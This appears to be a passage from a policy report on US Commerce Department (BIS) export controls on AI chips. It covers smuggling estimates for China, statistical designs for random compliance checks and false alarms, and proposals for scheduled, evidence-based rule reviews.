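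The timing suggests that politics played a part. BIS released the rule about a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. But the idea was older, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already described the rule as long-awaited and said it could help Commerce answer its critics. The scandal probably affected when BIS issued the rule more than whether it did, but the haste may help explain why BIS published so little evidence with it.

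### Why the rule came before the comments

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Most American agencies could not act this quickly, because the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires them to publish a proposal, consider public comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect.

Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export controls from these steps and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a company could not make the usual claim that an agency's choice of threshold was arbitrary. It could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under ECRA or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

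The exemption makes sense because if BIS had proposed the licence requirement for Malaysia in November and finished it the following summer, smugglers would have had more than half a year to buy everything they could. The rule gives some protection to shipments already in transit through a conditional 30-day clause.

The same power makes it easy to change policy. The Biden administration created the AI Diffusion Rule with an interim rule, and the Trump administration removed it with another. Companies had to adjust each time, and nobody had to show that the previous rule had failed.

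BIS is taking comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold, and how it adds up linked data centres, important subjects for industry to raise. The comments could also supply some of the missing evidence, because cloud companies know how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. BIS lets them submit confidential figures separately from a public version. But a company with many such customers may prefer not to comment, because doing so could invite questions about its licence.

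The comment period ends 29 days before existing data centres need their licences. If the comments showed that the threshold was badly chosen, BIS would have about four weeks to change it before operators had to cut off customers or risk their future supply of chips. ECRA sets no deadline for BIS to answer the comments or replace the interim rule with a final one, so the first version could stay in force for years.

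## What compliance records can show, and how they can guide changes to the rules

If the November rule stays in force for years, BIS will have to decide whether it is working. One test is whether fewer chips reach China illegally, but nobody has a count of those chips. The best-known estimates come from two research groups outside government, and their ranges are so wide that smuggling could halve without a detectable change in the estimates.

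### How researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives a more recent estimate: by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than two H100s. The central estimate for the number of individual chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 chips probably comes from this estimate, though that article does not name its source.

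The researchers' final figure is a weighted average of two estimates, one based on reported diversions and the other on sales by dealers in China. For the first, they added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips. They reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in smuggled chips (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

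The adjustment for undiscovered cases matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The assumption draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the discovery rate for diverted chips.

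Two cases also make up 83 percent of the total, with about 80,000 chips from the Super Micro prosecution and 50,000 from Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure counts chips that are unaccounted for. According to press reports, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China or in a warehouse that Nvidia did not visit. The model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

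The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In its model, smugglers are either shell companies that buy small batches from resellers or front companies that run real cloud businesses abroad, order in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that these claims are probably unreliable.

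Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, which is fairly close to CNAS's estimate. Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about Chinese dealers from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Neither estimate covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why known cases give only a minimum

Feldgoise told Tavenner that chip smuggling is like an iceberg, and that it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent of it is below the surface. The arithmetic is simple:

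total diverted = diverted chips found ÷ share found

If investigators have found 50,000 diverted chips, the total is 100,000 if half of all diversion stays hidden and 500,000 if nine-tenths does. The case files would be identical either way, so investigators cannot tell which total is right by reading them more closely. For the same reason, the shipments that C4ADS traced through trade data are a minimum.

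Even the minimum holds only if the chips in the known cases reached China. Epoch AI says its list of allegations, which adds up to roughly 290,000 H100-equivalents, is neither a minimum nor a maximum, but thinks the true total is almost certainly higher. Its own model supports slightly less confidence, since it gives about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

Trends in compliance records are also hard to interpret, because detected violations can rise when enforcement improves, even if smuggling does not increase. Suppose smugglers move 500,000 chips a year for two years, and investigators find 10 percent of them in the first year and 20 percent in the second. Known diversion doubles from 50,000 chips to 100,000, but this increase would not show that the rules were failing. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 62 BIS post-shipment checks on exports to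 China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the year after, so the number of bad results could have risen nearly fourfold with no change in how buyers behaved.

### What a random check can establish

Random checks avoid this problem because nobody has to find a smuggler first. As an illustration, suppose BIS picks 300 chips at random from a register of a million and finds all 300 in place. If smugglers had taken 1 percent of the million, the chance of picking 300 good chips would be

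0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5 percent. BIS could therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the diverted share was below 1 percent.

But 1 percent of a million chips is 10,000. That many H200s, running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, could train a model with 10^26 operations in under ten months. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, or 1,000 chips, BIS would have to check 3,000 chips and find none missing.

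The calculation assumes that the register is complete, since BIS cannot pick a chip that is not listed. It also assumes that a replica cannot pass the check.

How BIS spreads its sample across sites also matters, because smugglers often take whole servers or whole deliveries. Suppose one data centre in a hundred has sent all its chips to China. If BIS checks one chip at each of 300 sites, it will very probably find at least one of these data centres. If it saves on travel by checking 30 chips at each of ten sites, it will find none of them about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Pings make the wider sample affordable, and in CSET's simulations they always detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as visits did.

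BIS's current checks can't show how often exports in general violate the rules, because its staff choose shipments that look suspicious. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS rated 544 of them favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. That gives a violation rate of about 6 percent among the checks, or 20 percent if every unverified buyer is counted as a violator. The rate among all exports could be lower, because suspicious shipments should fail more often than ordinary ones, or higher, because a skilled smuggler's shipment may never look suspicious.

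The unfavourable share rose from 1 percent in the first year to 7 percent in the second. The increase could reflect more diversion or better targeting. BIS would struggle to tell which, because its specialists kept no supporting records of how they chose the shipments.

Targeted checks are still better for catching a particular smuggler. BIS needs both kinds of checks and should record their results separately so that nobody later averages them together.

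### Why many alarms would be false

A check that covers every chip has a different weakness, because it can flag more chips wrongly than correctly. In another invented example, smugglers have taken 1 percent of 100,000 chips. A location check that catches 90 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 900 diverted chips and 990 that were not diverted.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
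|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chips in place | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All chips | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 1,890 alarms, about 48 percent, are real. A rule that penalised owners after a single alarm would punish honest owners slightly more often than smugglers. The share of real alarms shrinks as smuggling falls. If smugglers had taken only 0.1 percent of the chips, the same check would raise 1,089 alarms, of which 90 would be real.

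BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks for all controlled goods in fiscal year 2025, so it could not easily send officers to follow up 1,890 alarms. Many of the alarms would probably concern the same buildings, however. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay measurements as a first filter and following up anomalies by video or in person. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first's, about 810 real cases and 10 false ones would remain. Repeating the delay measurement would not work as well, because a chip in Hanoi with a slow connection would probably fail again.

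To revise a rule, officials do not need to know which alarms are real. If they know the check's error rates, they can work back from the number of alarms:

diverted share = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 1%

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the error rates. If the false-alarm rate were really 1.5 percent, the same 1,890 alarms would imply that smugglers had taken only about 0.4 percent of the chips. To measure the error rates, BIS would have to test the system on chips whose location it already knew, including some that a cooperating company had moved without telling the people running the check.

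### Matching the evidence to the change

The House Select Committee on the CCP has listed the ways Chinese companies obtain chips and chipmaking tools, and recommends a separate response to each. This is sensible because a rule aimed at one route may do nothing about another.

| What officials find | A change that fits | A change that would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| One reseller's chips keep disappearing | A letter to its suppliers, or an Entity List entry | Licences for the whole country |
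| Many sellers in one country lose chips | Licences for that country, or shared customs records | Listing sellers one at a time |
| Buyers in several countries have the same hidden owner | Restrictions that follow the parent company | Location checks |
| Chips stay in place but Chinese companies rent them | Licences for large rentals and reports on customers | More inspections of buildings |
| Replicas pass inspections | Signed replies from the chips, and independent auditors | More visits of the same kind |
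| Random checks repeatedly find every chip | Less frequent reports, or no licence | Keeping every duty indefinitely |

When comparing countries, officials should look at the rate of missing chips as well as the total. Suppose 500 of 250,000 chips are missing in one country and 200 of 10,000 in another. The first country is missing more chips, but the second is missing a larger share, 2 percent compared with 0.2 percent. A licence requirement for the second country would burden far fewer honest buyers for each diverted chip it might stop.

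Problems involving ownership are harder to match to a remedy because basic figures are often missing, such as how many chips sellers supplied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad before the May 2026 guidance. BIS could ask the sellers for this number and use it in deciding whether to extend its suspension of the rule on listed companies' affiliates again in January 2027.

Rented chips are the clearest example of what officials can miss when they use the wrong record. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about as much as all the servers in the Super Micro case. At roughly 36,000 TPP each, the chips would provide about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold in the November rule. A location check would have found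 nothing wrong if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

Licence files can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating how much computing power a country has gained. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of 879,868 approved chips labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Someone who judged the January policy by approvals would have thought that China had already gained an enormous amount of computing power. To measure the actual gain, officials would need delivery records and a count of the chips in use.

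Good records should also let BIS loosen a rule. Suppose it made 3,000 random checks at American-owned data centres in Malaysia over two years and found every chip. It would then have a decent case for replacing the data centres' monthly purchase reports with half-yearly ones. It should still make some random checks so that it can tell if the data centres become less careful. A company that has no recorded violations only because nobody has inspected it has not earned the same relief.

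### How smugglers and honest companies respond

When a rule is based on last year's cases, smugglers learn from it which routes to avoid. If BIS requires licences for Malaysia, some orders will probably move to Vietnam. Rule changes can also increase smuggling. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20. The new restriction gave buyers a stronger reason to use the grey market.

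BIS should not judge a rule only by the route it closes. After the November rule, for example, it should check whether hardware purchases have risen in countries without a licence requirement, as well as whether diversions have fallen in the five countries on the list. Random checks are the hardest for smugglers to adapt to because they follow no pattern. BIS could publish how many checks it made and how many chips were missing while keeping its criteria for targeted inspections secret.

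Punishing companies for the losses they report may also discourage honest companies from checking their chips. Suppose one company audits its 10,000 chips and reports that 40 are missing, while its competitor never does an audit and reports none. The first company's record looks worse. If BIS punishes it and leaves the competitor alone, other companies will learn not to audit.

BIS can reduce this problem by comparing companies only on checks it imposes on all of them, and by treating a refusal to answer as a bad result. It could also promise lower penalties to companies that report missing chips promptly. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also writes that the Commerce Department stresses enforcement and engages less with industry.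 Higher penalties may make companies more careful about whom they sell to, but could also make them less willing to tell BIS when a sale has gone wrong.

CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial misconduct. The Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. A reward that large could bring in records from companies that would never report themselves. The tips would still not show how common diversion was, because they would come only from places where someone was willing to talk.

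### Whether less diversion means that a control works

Even a perfect count of diverted chips would not show whether the controls are achieving their purpose. Tang and Tran point out that the US government has not decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops. Diversion could fall to zero because smugglers had given up, because Washington had licensed the same chips, or because Chinese factories had started making good substitutes. The controls would be achieving their purpose in the first case, but perhaps not in the others.

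A better measure would be the total computing power available to Chinese developers, broken down by source. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. CNAS estimated that they provided between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training that China newly acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 percent. If these estimates are roughly right, stopping smuggling would matter a great deal. But a full account would also need to include licensed imports, Chinese production and chips rented abroad.

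Prices could also help officials judge whether enforcement is working. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If this premium rose while demand stayed the same, enforcement would probably be making chips harder to get, even if investigators found no more cases. Officials would have to allow for other causes of price changes, such as a new Chinese chip or a popular new AI model.

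The SCALE Act, which the House Select Committee on the CCP supports, would tie export limits to China's own production capacity. That capacity is more closely related to the purpose of the controls than a count of missing chips, but it is hard to measure from outside China. The committee cites an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If a higher estimate led to higher export limits, Chinese companies would have a reason to exaggerate their output.

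### What Congress and the auditors can see

U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Commerce Department to report on part of the trade every year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For each licence application it covers, the report must name the applicant and the buyer, describe the item, estimate its value and give the decision. It must also give the date, place and result of end-use checks. Akin Gump points out that Congress could already have asked for all this. Under the act, the committees should receive the same information each year without a request, so their staff can compare one year with the next.

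The law leaves out most of the AI chip trade, because it covers only buyers that are both in a D:5 country and on the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List. A sale to Megaspeed in Singapore would not be in the report. Most of the Chinese companies approved to buy H200s would probably be left out too, since the January rule excludes military users and companies on the Entity List. The law also requires the results of "any end-use checks", but its opening sentence may limit these to checks on the same listed buyers. Congress could fix both problems by extending the law to all 3A090 chips, wherever the buyer is.

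Only the totals are public, and Commerce must leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation. Exporters still worried about leaks. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that suing after a leak would be too late to prevent the damage to a company's reputation. The first report was due in August 2026, and it is unclear whether Commerce met the deadline.

Auditors can examine what the annual report leaves out. The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025) recommended better workforce planning and information sharing at BIS. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it urged BIS to give the other agencies that review licences all the relevant information and to consult them before changing licence conditions. The Defense and Energy Departments may know things about a buyer that BIS does not, so BIS could remove a necessary condition if it doesn't consult them.

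Audits by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General test whether BIS follows its own procedures. They found serious failures, but even if BIS closed every file on time, it could still be inspecting the wrong buyers. The office has said it will report separately on any problems it finds in how BIS selects checks for China. BIS also plans to replace its case system instead of adding automatic reminders to the old one. The new system should record whether staff chose each check at random or because of a suspicion. That information would be hard to reconstruct later, and recording it from the start would take almost no extra work.

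### Whether BIS has the staff to use the evidence

More data would not help much if BIS staff had no time to read it. Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS's licensing side grew by only one position, to 218, while enforcement grew by 76. The November rule has since added licence requirements for five countries. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a notice about a Bloomberg article, says staffing shortages, licensing bottlenecks and shifting policy could slow American chip exports.

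Delays can be evidence that a rule needs to change. If BIS takes four months to approve buyers that it almost always approves, the burden of the requirement may outweigh its benefit. BIS could then create a faster route for those buyers and use the time saved to investigate others. A low refusal rate alone would not justify this, because the requirement might be deterring bad buyers from applying.

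Enforcement is also short of money. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice the $55 million it gave as BIS's annual budget for export enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald think even the budget increase the administration has requested would not fully close the gap.

*Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would reform the licensing process and set up technical advisory committees. Outside engineers could help BIS choose thresholds, though many of the people who know most about AI chips work for companies that sell them. A few statisticians could probably handle the smaller task of drawing random samples and measuring error rates.

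### Reviewing the rules on a schedule

BIS already revises its chip rules often, but without a fixed timetable or published criteria for judging whether they work. Companies cannot tell what evidence would lead BIS to tighten a rule, or whether a good compliance record would ever lead it to relax one.

A yearly review could require BIS to publish, for each country, the number of random checks, the number of missing chips, the number of alarms it had followed up and the average time it took to decide a licence. BIS could also announce in advance which results would make it act. The thresholds below are only illustrations:

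- If random checks show with 95 percent confidence that more than 1 percent of a country's chips are missing, BIS proposes a new control within 90 days.
- If they show with the same confidence that less than 0.1 percent are missing for two years running, BIS proposes to remove a requirement or explains why it will not.
- If BIS has not followed up half of the previous year's alarms, it adds no new reporting duties until it has dealt with the backlog.

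These triggers work only if the sample is large enough. If 3 chips out of 300 are missing, the share in the sample is 1 percent, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. BIS would need to find at least 7 of the 300 missing to be 95 percent confident that the true share was above 1 percent. To meet the second trigger, BIS would need to make about 3,000 checks a year and find no missing chips.

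Smugglers could learn from a published trigger how many chips they can divert before BIS responds. BIS could reduce this risk by investigating every confirmed diversion, whatever the total, and using the triggers only for changes to the general rules. It should also be free to act sooner on intelligence that it cannot publish. The triggers should not require one particular response, since the same number of missing chips could come from one dishonest reseller or from fifty.

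Congress would also have to decide what happens if BIS misses a review. If the rule expired automatically, buyers in China could wait and place their orders as soon as it lapsed, but if it stayed in force, BIS could ignore the review. A reasonable compromise would keep the licence requirement but suspend BIS's power to add new reporting duties until it published the review's results.

An outside body should also evaluate BIS's rules. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office, which can already obtain the confidential files, to repeat the calculations each year and publish the totals without naming the companies.
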